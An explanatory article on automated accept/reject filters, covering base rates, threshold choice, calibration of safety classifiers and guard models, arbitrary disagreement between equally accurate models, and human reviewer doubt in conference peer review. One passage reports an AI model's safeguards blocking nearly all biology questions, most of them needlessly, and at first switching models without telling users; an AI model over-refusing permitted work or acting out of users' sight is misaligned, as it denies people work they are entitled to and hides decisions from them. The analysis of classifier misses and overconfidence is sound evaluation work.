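# Automated filters that answer only yes or no: testing, tracing and appealing their decisions

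## What automated filters do, and how small error rates become many errors

An automated filter is a computer system that accepts or rejects incoming items, usually before any person has looked at them. The items may be posts on a social network, user accounts, job applications, benefit claims or questions typed to an AI model. Email spam filters are the most familiar example. Organisations use filters mainly because more items arrive than any staff could review. In content moderation, they also use filters because reading the worst material harms the people who do it.

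Most modern filters work the same way. A classifier, which is a statistical model that engineers have trained on many labelled examples, gives each incoming item a score, such as 0.83, for how strongly it resembles the kind of item the filter is meant to stop. The system rejects the item if the score is at or above a threshold. An action then follows, such as deleting the post or closing the account. In many systems, everyone else sees only a yes or no, without the score or any other sign of doubt. With a threshold of 0.80, a post that scored 0.81 and a post that scored 0.99 get the same label.

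Some filters never produce a graded score. In hash matching, software computes a digital fingerprint of a file and checks whether it is on a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. The AI company Anthropic uses this method alongside a classifier that looks for images no list yet contains. The classifier has to estimate, so its results can be borderline. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, hash matching produced 12,614 and the classifier 2,018.

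### Where filters operate

Spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash matching are decades old, but platforms at first used them for a limited range of material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, dates their wider use to the late 2010s. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any human saw it. In 2020 the pandemic reduced the human moderation workforce while people spent more time online, and platforms automated more of the work. EFF asked at the time that the increased automation be temporary, but in 2026 it concluded that automation had become permanent.

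Public counts are best for content removal, because EU law requires online platforms to file a record of each restriction they impose. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion such records for the preceding 180 days, about 21 million a day, from 367 platforms. The platforms marked 43% of these decisions as fully automated. Most of the records have little to do with speech. A few marketplaces dominate the volume, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives a better figure for social media, 630 million records from the eight largest platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Both totals count only restrictions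 and omit items that a filter examined and let through.

Account bans are fewer, but still too many for a person to read through. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. That figure does not separate automatic bans from those its staff decided.

The largest figure for job applications comes from a lawsuit. Derek Mobley, an applicant over forty, is suing Workday, whose software employers use to receive and process applications, and alleges that its AI features discriminate by age, race and disability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) records Workday's statement that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform since September 2020. This is an upper limit on the number of rejections its AI could have affected, because employers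 can leave the AI features off. Workday also denies that the software rejects anyone by itself.

There is no comparable total for fraud and eligibility checks on benefit claims. *Screening & Scoring*, a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists them alongside tenant screening, credit scoring and child-welfare risk assessments. Its investigators found 29 automated decision systems in use at 20 agencies of the District of Columbia's government.

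Automated filters also screen requests to AI models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, for subjects such as biological weapons and hacking. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so up to one session in twenty had at least one.

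Language model developers filter the text they gather from the web to choose which pages a model will learn from. Nobody notifies the people who wrote the rejected pages.

### A million items a day

A filter can make two kinds of error. A wrongful rejection, or false positive, occurs when it rejects an acceptable item. A miss, or false negative, occurs when it accepts a violating or unsuitable one. The number of each depends on both the filter's quality and what people submit to it, though the second factor is easy to overlook.

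Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, and 1% of them, or 10,000, break its rules. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all incoming items that the filter should reject. Suppose also that the filter catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts (its recall) and wrongly rejects 1% of the acceptable ones (its false-positive rate).

Of the 10,000 violating posts, the filter rejects 9,000 and misses 1,000. It also rejects 9,900 of the 990,000 acceptable posts. Its precision, the share of rejected posts that are actually violating, is therefore 9,000 / 18,900, or about 48%. This means a rejected post is slightly more likely to be acceptable than violating. Over a year, the platform wrongly rejects about 3.6 million posts.

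The filter still decides 989,100 of the million posts correctly, which is an accuracy of 98.9%. Accuracy in this sense is close to worthless when violations are rare, because a filter that accepted every post would score higher, at 99.0%, and catch no violations. Real disclosures have the same weakness. Trujillo and colleagues found that, for late 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100% and a recall of 52%.

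In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

As violations become rarer, the first term in the denominator shrinks while the second hardly changes, because nearly all the items are acceptable and the filter still rejects 1% of them. In the table, only the base rate changes; the filter and the total of one million posts stay the same.

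| Base rate | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Missed | Precision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8.3% | 99.0% |

As the base rate falls, accuracy rises slightly but precision falls sharply. The 10% row might describe a queue of posts that other users have already reported, and the 0.1% row all the posts on a site where few posts break the rules. If a company tests a filter on the reported posts and then runs it on the whole site, more than nine in ten of its rejections will be wrong, even though the software is the same. To get back to 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, with recall unchanged, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

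The filter in the example wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable posts, and 52% of its rejections are wrong. People call both percentages "the error rate", which makes them easy to confuse. An often-repeated figure about Meta, Facebook's parent company, is ambiguous in this way. EFF reports that, according to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta's terrorism filters incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the filters deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%. If 77% were the false-positive rate, Meta would have been deleting about three-quarters of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which is hardly credible. The figure is several years old, but it shows that a filter can perform far worse in one language than a company-wide average would suggest.

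Sometimes the operator accepts low precision on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including very likely harmless ones as a safety margin, because a single miss might help someone build a weapon. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on narrower rules. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, and the company checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. If both findings hold, more than four in five of the earlier biology rejections were unnecessary by the new rules. The original caution may well have been sensible, but the students and doctors it affected could not tell from a fallback whether their question had been borderline or had looked dangerous.

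The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms across the EU have reversed almost 50 million decisions after users appealed. Ordinary filters will produce errors on this scale if they check enough items and only a small share of them break the rules.

### What a bare verdict hides, and from whom

A person who learns only that a filter rejected something may not know the score, the reason or the rule. Without the score, they cannot tell whether the case was borderline or flagrant. Without the reason, they do not know which provision the item broke or which part of it triggered the filter. Without the rule, they cannot work out what the filter would have accepted.

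Workday's hiring software shows how the detail in a score can be lost in stages. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a grade of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". (Unlike a high moderation score, a high grade here helps the applicant.) The applicant gets at most a rejection email. The grades became a legal difficulty when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed older applicants to proceed together if Workday's AI had denied them a "recommendation". The court did not decide whether "good" counts as a recommendation or only "strong" does. It ordered the two sides to work out a cut-off, so in effect they had to choose a threshold years after the decisions.

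The classifiers on Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The user sees a notice that the model has switched but isn't told why, so they may search their own question for the offending phrase when it is somewhere else.

When one organisation buys its filter from another, the filter's rules are often unknown. EPIC complains that vendors of proprietary screening tools often refuse to disclose how the tools work, and Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* makes the same complaint about social media platforms. Publishing the written rules helps only partly. Anthropic's biology classifier learned from examples that the company prepared from a written set of rules, and the boundary a classifier learns may not match the written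 rules in every case.

Explaining one part of a filter's decision doesn't explain the rest. A writer who sees a score of 0.83 still doesn't know which sentence to change, and a notice that names the broken rule doesn't show whether the decision was close. In rare cases, users aren't told the verdict at all. One group of safeguards on Fable 5 at first acted without informing users. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, and made the fallbacks visible.

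The person affected by an automated decision usually knows the least about it. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, and to belong to the group they must show that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. A rejection email cannot show whether it did. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI did any of these things.

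An appeal reviewer is better placed because they have the item and the written rules. But if the case file contains only the verdict, the reviewer can't tell whether the item's score was close to the filter's threshold, or review the doubtful cases first.

Outside auditors have many cases but little information about each. The EU's records contain only metadata, and Trujillo and colleagues note that nobody can link them directly to particular posts. Auditors can count rejections but cannot check whether they were right, so they cannot calculate precision. They cannot calculate recall either, because the records leave out accepted items.

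Even the operator may not know whether a filter works if it bought the filter from another company. An employer using Workday sees a grade and knows whom it hired. Workday knows how its software produces the grade, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. Testing whether a "low" grade means anything would require information from both companies.

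In nearly all these cases, a score existed at least for the moment when a machine compared it with a threshold. How does passing on only the yes or no affect the people who have to test, trace and contest these decisions?

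## From a graded score to a yes or no: what the threshold discards

A computer can easily compare a score with a threshold, but choosing the threshold is harder, because someone has to decide how bad a wrong yes is compared with a wrong no.

### Choosing the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an item breaks the rules, C_fp the cost of a wrongful rejection and C_fn the cost of a miss. Rejecting the item is a mistake only if it was acceptable, so the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p) × C_fp. Accepting it is a mistake only if it was violating, so the expected cost of accepting is p × C_fn. The filter should therefore reject when

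(1 − p) × C_fp ≤ p × C_fn,

and solving for p gives

p ≥ t*, where t* = C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful rejection. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, and the filter will reject many items that are probably acceptable. Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked reflects a ratio of this kind. If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad as a miss, the filter should reject only at 4/5, or 0.8, and above. The table covers this last case, counting a miss as 1 and a wrongful rejection as 4.

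| Score | Expected cost of rejecting | Expected cost of accepting | Output | Saving over the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | accept | 1.50 |
| 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | accept | 0.05 |
| 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | reject | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 | reject | 0.95 |

The posts scored 0.79 and 0.81 carry almost the same risk, but the filter accepts the first and rejects the second. It also rejects the post scored 0.99, where the benefit of rejecting is 19 times as large as at 0.81. About one in five posts scored 0.81 is acceptable, compared with about one in a hundred scored 0.99.

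The four-to-one ratio is a value judgement, and a site for children might reasonably choose a different one from a political forum. Someone who knows that the threshold is 0.8 and that the scores are probabilities can work out the ratio and argue with it, but the verdicts alone don't reveal it. A platform that buys only verdicts from a vendor also adopts the vendor's ratio. If the platform thinks both errors are equally bad, it would want to reject the items scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but it can't tell them apart from the other accepted items.

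Many operators never write down a cost ratio. Instead, they raise the threshold until the filter wrongly rejects no more than, say, 1% of acceptable items in a test. Choosing that limit also implies a view of how serious the two kinds of error are relative to each other.

### When 0.8 does not mean 80%

The formula assumes that the score is a probability, but often it isn't. Classifiers usually end with a function that maps their output to the range from 0 to 1, which makes any score look like a probability. A score can also be the probability of something other than breaking a rule. Google's Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, scores text from 0 to 1, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes the score as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. Many platforms allow some text that readers find toxic.

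A score is calibrated if it matches how often items are actually violating, so about 80% of items scored 0.8 should be violating. The same score can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two "System One" models, a recent type that returns a choice or a probability instead of written text. When the model Jev had a confidence of 0.8 or more, it was right 94% of the time in sorting Bluesky posts into safe and unsafe, but 68% of the time in identifying which community rule, if any, a Reddit comment broke. At the same confidence level, the other model, Laya, was right only 28% of the time when matching sentences to Facebook's hate-speech policies with the policy names masked.

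The usual summary of these gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, acc(b) is the share of verdicts in the bin that were correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Confidence means confidence in the verdict, so with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence that the item is acceptable. Suppose a filter's verdicts fall into two bins. One has 600 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 85% are correct, and the other has 400 with an average confidence of 0.65, of which 60% are correct. The filter's ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

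*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this for six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with ECEs from about 0.13 to 0.37. Temperature scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a fixed number (the temperature) and converts back. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and about 0.62 at 9.0.

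Hu notes that temperature scaling changed none of the verdicts. That is true with a threshold of 0.5, because temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. With any other fixed threshold, recalibration changes verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, needed a temperature of 9.0. Suppose an operator sets its threshold at 0.8 because wrongful rejections seem four times as bad as misses. A raw score of 0.8 from this model corresponds to a probability of about 0.54. The operator is therefore treating a wrongful rejection as only 1.2 times as bad as a miss, and could not tell this from the verdicts.

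A filter with a low ECE can still perform badly. One that gave every post a score equal to the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but catch nothing. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the models Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items.

Like precision, calibration depends on the base rate. In a test where half the items are violating, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that four violating items receive that score for every acceptable one. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rules, acceptable posts are 99 times as common as violating ones. If the posts are otherwise similar, only about 4 in every 103 posts scored 0.8, or 4%, will be violating. An operator who recalibrates a filter on a balanced benchmark has to do it again on real traffic before the threshold formula applies.

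Even an imperfect confidence score can still reveal problems that a yes-or-no verdict hides. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of 11 models with hate-speech labels from annotators of different genders and ethnicities. Some models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. A test that recorded only whether each verdict was right would have missed the low confidence.

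### Are guard models better calibrated?

Guard models are language models trained specifically to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The evidence on their calibration is mixed. According to Hu, an earlier audit by Hongfu Liu and colleagues, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks and found overconfidence. In Hu's own comparison, four guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful material respectively.

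Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, got worse results from five guards on public comments that people had rated for toxicity. Their ECEs ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. Most also ranked the comments poorly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The five guards' AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.83, and Granite Guardian, which had the lowest ECE, scored only 0.59. The material probably explains much of the difference from Hu's results, since developers train guards to catch clear policy violations and many of these comments were borderline.

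The guards that classify best do not always give the most reliable confidence estimates. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted the errors that guards made with more than 90% confidence. It found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but gave less reliable confidence estimates than the guard the paper introduced. An operator who chose a guard by accuracy alone would discover this only when trying to use its scores.

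### Two ways to get a score from a language model

When a language model acts as a filter, an operator can get a confidence figure in two ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it produces text. The operator can make the model answer in a fixed format and read the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" where the verdict appears. The second is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 1 to 10.

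Hu found that the written number was better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six general-purpose models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error was 0.19 for the written number and 0.37 for the token probabilities. But the token probabilities ranked the verdicts better, tending to give the wrong ones the lowest confidence.

The ranking matters most when an operator can tolerate very few wrongful rejections. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds that rejected at most 1% of acceptable items. The model QwQ-32B caught an average of 30.6% of unsafe items with token probabilities when it answered directly, but 10.0% with written confidence, and none on several datasets.

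A model's written confidence takes only a few values. If 5% of acceptable items all receive the top value, the only way to bring wrongful rejections down to 1% is to reject nothing. Token probabilities vary continuously, so operators can set the threshold almost anywhere, but they can't always get these probabilities. OpenAI's interface hides them for gpt-5.4-mini, so Hu could obtain only the written figure.

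Chegini and colleagues found that when models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, overall accuracy rose, but scores moved towards 0 and 1, even for wrong verdicts. For one harmless request that a model wrongly flagged, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% by the end. A safety classifier they trained for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe items at the 1% limit without reasoning and 13.8% with it. In a related task, detecting made-up answers, averaging the scores from the two modes recovered much of the loss.

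Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. Publishing those scores would add almost nothing to the verdicts, because they were nearly all binary before any threshold was applied. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Na tested only one reasoning guard, but the result is consistent with what Chegini and colleagues saw across several models.

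### Contested posts and costly mistakes

People who ask how confident a filter was may want to find the posts that reasonable people would disagree about, or the posts where the automatic decision is likely to be a serious mistake. Yadav tested whether one number can be used to find both kinds of post.

The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection in which several raters judged each comment. The share of raters who called a comment toxic shows both how toxic it seemed and how much they disagreed. About 25,000 were a random sample of comments, and the rest came from a selection that included extra comments on which raters had split. The filter was an unnamed System One model that cost $0.000025 per comment, and the whole study cost $3.80.

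The model ranked comments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its scores were far too high. In the random sample, when it gave a comment a score of 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. The ECE for that sample, measured against the share of raters, was 0.33. Recalibrating with a flexible curve fitted to the raters' answers reduced the ECE to 0.13, which is still large.

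Yadav then treated scores near 0.5 as a sign of uncertainty and checked whether they picked out the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. They did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46, and the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was −0.04. One sarcastic comment scored 0.96 although only 30% of raters had called it toxic.

Asking narrower questions worked better. In the same call, the model also answered whether the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. Yadav averaged how undecided these six answers were, and the average detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.60. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

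The result was the opposite for avoiding serious mistakes. Yadav set the penalty for a miss at 5, a wrongful rejection at 1 and a human review at 0.5, then compared ways of choosing which comments to send to a person. Choosing comments with scores nearest 0.5 gave a combined penalty of 0.504, where lower is better. Choosing by the six narrower questions gave 0.542, about the same as choosing at random (0.546).

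The contested comments were a poor choice for review because of the costs involved. If a comment has a true probability of 0.5 of being toxic, rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.5. A review costs the same, so it saves nothing. At the cost-minimising threshold of 0.167, accepting or rejecting a comment automatically has an expected cost of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. The best comments to review are therefore those whose probability of being toxic is near 0.167.

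Raw scores near 0.5 picked out these comments only by luck. The model's scores were so inflated that a raw 0.5 corresponded to a true probability of about 0.24, not far from the threshold of 0.167. After Yadav recalibrated the scores, choosing the comments nearest 0.5 did worse than random, at 0.554, while choosing those nearest the threshold again gave 0.504. Raw confidence beat the narrower questions in 12 of the 15 combinations of costs that Yadav tried, but lost when a miss was only twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. The study doesn't establish that raw confidence is generally a good guide to costly errors.

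A single list ordered by "confidence" cannot put both the comments nearest 0.5 and the comments nearest 0.167 first, because they are different comments. But an accurate estimate of how many raters would object could produce both rankings, because each reader could measure its distance from the point that matters to them. Some specialist models come closer to providing such an estimate. On a smaller set of 435 comments, Perspective's own uncertainty identified disagreement better than narrower questions did (0.75 against 0.68), although Google had trained Perspective on this same collection. A calibrated score is therefore more useful than a label such as "low confidence", which fixes in advance what the uncertainty is about.

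The study has several weaknesses. The narrower questions' advantage shrank to 0.61 against 0.56 on the 435 comments, and they were of no use on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech collection, where they scored 0.52. Yadav tested one version of one product, which may have been trained on the public comments, and other raters might have disagreed about different things. A comparison with 14 frontier models used only 56 comments. The cheap model's AUROC was 0.83, and theirs ranged from 0.84 to 0.905. Only the best of them was clearly ahead statistically, but 56 comments are too few to show that the cheap model is as good as the other 13.

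### Equally accurate filters that disagree

A single filter's score doesn't show all the doubt about a decision. Two filters can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular items, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. One filter may reject a post that the other accepts, with no reason to prefer either.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured this with an older kind of language model. They trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. On 34% of test items, at least two of the 35 gave opposite verdicts. With a second classifier and 16 versions, the figure was 24%. Human raters had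 agreed unanimously on some of the sentences that the versions disagreed about.

The 34% figure counts an item if even one version disagrees with the others, so it tends to grow as researchers train more versions. If a platform had deployed a different one of the 35 versions, about 8% of its verdicts would have changed on average. That is the better figure for someone wondering whether the verdict on their own post depended on which version was deployed. The test sets were also deliberately difficult, and the published model got only 58% to 83% of items right on them, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer conflicts. Conflicts among the 35 versions were spread unevenly, affecting about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones.

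A score near the threshold may hint that a verdict is fragile, but Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can identify fragile verdicts by studying one model. An operator would have to train several models and compare them, and keeping their scores would also help the comparison. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) criticises methods that compare only yes-or-no outputs for discarding the information in each model's confidence.

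Operators who use a ready-made language model may never train anything, but they still make arbitrary choices when they write the prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where differently structured prompts give similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Hu swapped the letters A and B that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap reversed whether the model leaned towards false alarms or misses. Rewording the instructions had that effect in only one combination. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that verdicts can also depend on which other items the operator submits in the same batch.

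The choice of model also affects the verdict. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked models to justify their decisions on Bluesky posts by citing the platform's rules. Two models cited similar rules when they agreed on a verdict, but often cited different ones when they disagreed. Posts labelled rude by one model were often labelled safe by another. These disagreements are less arbitrary than those caused by a random seed, since they may reflect different readings of the policy.

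Showing the score would not remove the arbitrariness. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) gave automated systems consumer complaints rewritten in different styles. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. The graded scores varied less than the labels did, but when the researchers turned the scores into decisions that granted money equally often, the decisions conflicted almost as much as before. A reviewer who can see the score at least knows which complaints were close enough for the wording to matter.

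## How human reviewers express doubt, and how far it can be trusted

Human reviewers also have to end with a yes or a no, but many organisations let them record doubt along the way. The best evidence about that doubt comes from people who screen papers for literature reviews or judge them for conferences.

### What reviewers can report, and what happens next

A systematic review tries to find and combine all the studies on a question. Reviewers search databases, often get back thousands of records, and reject most of them after reading only the title and abstract. Many teams allow a third answer besides "include" and "exclude". For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software-testing research, two people independently marked each record "include", "maybe" or "exclude" and gave a one-line reason. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*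 (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) used "unclear" for abstracts with too little information for a confident decision. Both reviews kept the doubtful records. This can mean some unnecessary reading, but nobody is likely to look again at a relevant study once it has been rejected.

When two reviewers disagree, they usually talk it over or ask a third person, as in *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*. The published list then gives one answer without showing that they disagreed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) is an exception because its records include both reviewers' first labels, a flag where they disagreed and the third person's decision, so a later reader can see which papers were contested.

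NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks both reviewers and area chairs how sure they are. Each reviewer rates their own confidence from 1 ("an educated guess") to 5 (absolutely certain). An area chair then reads the reviews, recommends a decision and picks one of four statements: the decision is certain, it could move up a grade, it could move down a grade, or the chair is unsure and wants to discuss the paper with a senior colleague. Chairs must also justify a decision that the reviews don't clearly support, for example because the reviewers were split. Authors never see which statement the chair picked, but they do get the reviews, with their scores, and the chair's explanation. They therefore know much more about how close the decision was than someone whose post a filter has removed.

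Reviewers also hedge in their written comments, with phrases such as "it seems" or "I suspect". A chair may take these into account, but there is no rule for handling a review that contains many of them.

### Are reviewers right to be unsure?

Recording doubt is worthwhile only if it helps predict who is likely to be wrong. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) tested whether two people could use each other's confidence. Both members of a pair saw two brief displays and privately decided which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight were more accurate than their better member alone, even when they weren't told whether their answers were right. But pairs with very different eyesight were less accurate than their better member.

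The researchers explained both results with a model in which each person communicates how sure they are and the pair follows the surer one. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each person can see the difference, the pair's joint sensitivity is

*s*_pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

Two equally good observers therefore do 1.41 times as well together as either does alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, as sensitive. If the weaker one is only 20% as sensitive, the pair does 15% worse than the better member. A weak observer's confidence comes mostly from chance, but the pair gives it as much weight as the stronger observer's. A third reader settling a disagreement between a specialist and a novice could make the same mistake by trusting whichever sounded surer.

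"Maybe" votes also seem to be informative. The two reviewers who screened records for *LLM-Based Test Oracles* agreed on whether to keep a record 90.4% of the time. If that figure covers all 385 records in their final count, they disagreed on about 37. Only eight of those disagreements were between "include" and "exclude", so in the other 29 or so, one reviewer had marked the record as doubtful by voting "maybe".

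Written hedges are a much weaker guide. Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, compared confidence ratings with the text of about 34,000 conference reviews, using a trained model to find hedged sentences. The least confident reviewers wrote two hedged sentences on average, and the most confident wrote five. But confident reviewers also wrote much longer reviews, averaging 27 sentences against 12, so the share of hedged sentences was between about 14% and 19% at every level of confidence. Counting hedges to find doubtful reviews would therefore mostly turn up confident reviewers. Many of the most common hedge words, such as "would" and "could", probably introduce polite suggestions.

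Wu and colleagues conclude that the ratings and the text agree well, but that agreement is hard to see in these numbers. Their study also doesn't show whether confident reviewers were right more often. Testing that would require comparing each verdict with another verdict on the same paper.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice compared the decisions of separate committees on the same papers. In 2014, its programme chairs picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examines the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling reviewers that a second committee was reading the same paper, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

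| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row shows how often the committees would disagree if each accepted the same share of papers, *a*, but picked them at random. The rate would be 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is 35.1% when *a* is 0.227. The real committees in 2021 disagreed on 23.0% of papers, about a third less often. That figure counts as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Excluding those papers raises it to 26.6%, although both committees would probably have rejected most of them.

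Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual taste. They split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Once they had removed the effect of harshness or generosity, shared quality explained about half of the remaining variation and personal opinion explained the other half.

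The 2021 data can also show whether the chairs' doubts were useful. If we count a borderline acceptance by one committee as agreeing with a rejection by the other, and a borderline rejection as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. The chairs had therefore flagged roughly 60 of the 203 conflicts as close calls. Some of the fall in disagreement is automatic, because a looser definition of agreement can only reduce the number of conflicts.

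The chairs' certainty was less reliable. If the conference had accepted only the papers that chairs did not mark as ones that could move down, one committee would have turned down 63.2% of the other's choices, compared with 50.6% under the actual decisions. A stricter standard always makes it harder for two committees to pick the same papers, but Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that these choices were also closer to random, with a 25% improvement over chance instead of 35%.

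Even unanimous committees sometimes disagreed with each other. On 24 papers, every member of one committee favoured acceptance and every member of the other favoured rejection. A rule that sent papers to a third reader only when a committee's own vote was split would have missed all 24. Requests for specialist help were also unreliable. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

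After the decisions were released, the organisers showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought. In 48% of the answers the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right. The organisers received answers for fewer than half of the disputed papers. Authors were even more overconfident. Their median estimate of their paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, when the real rate was about 26%.

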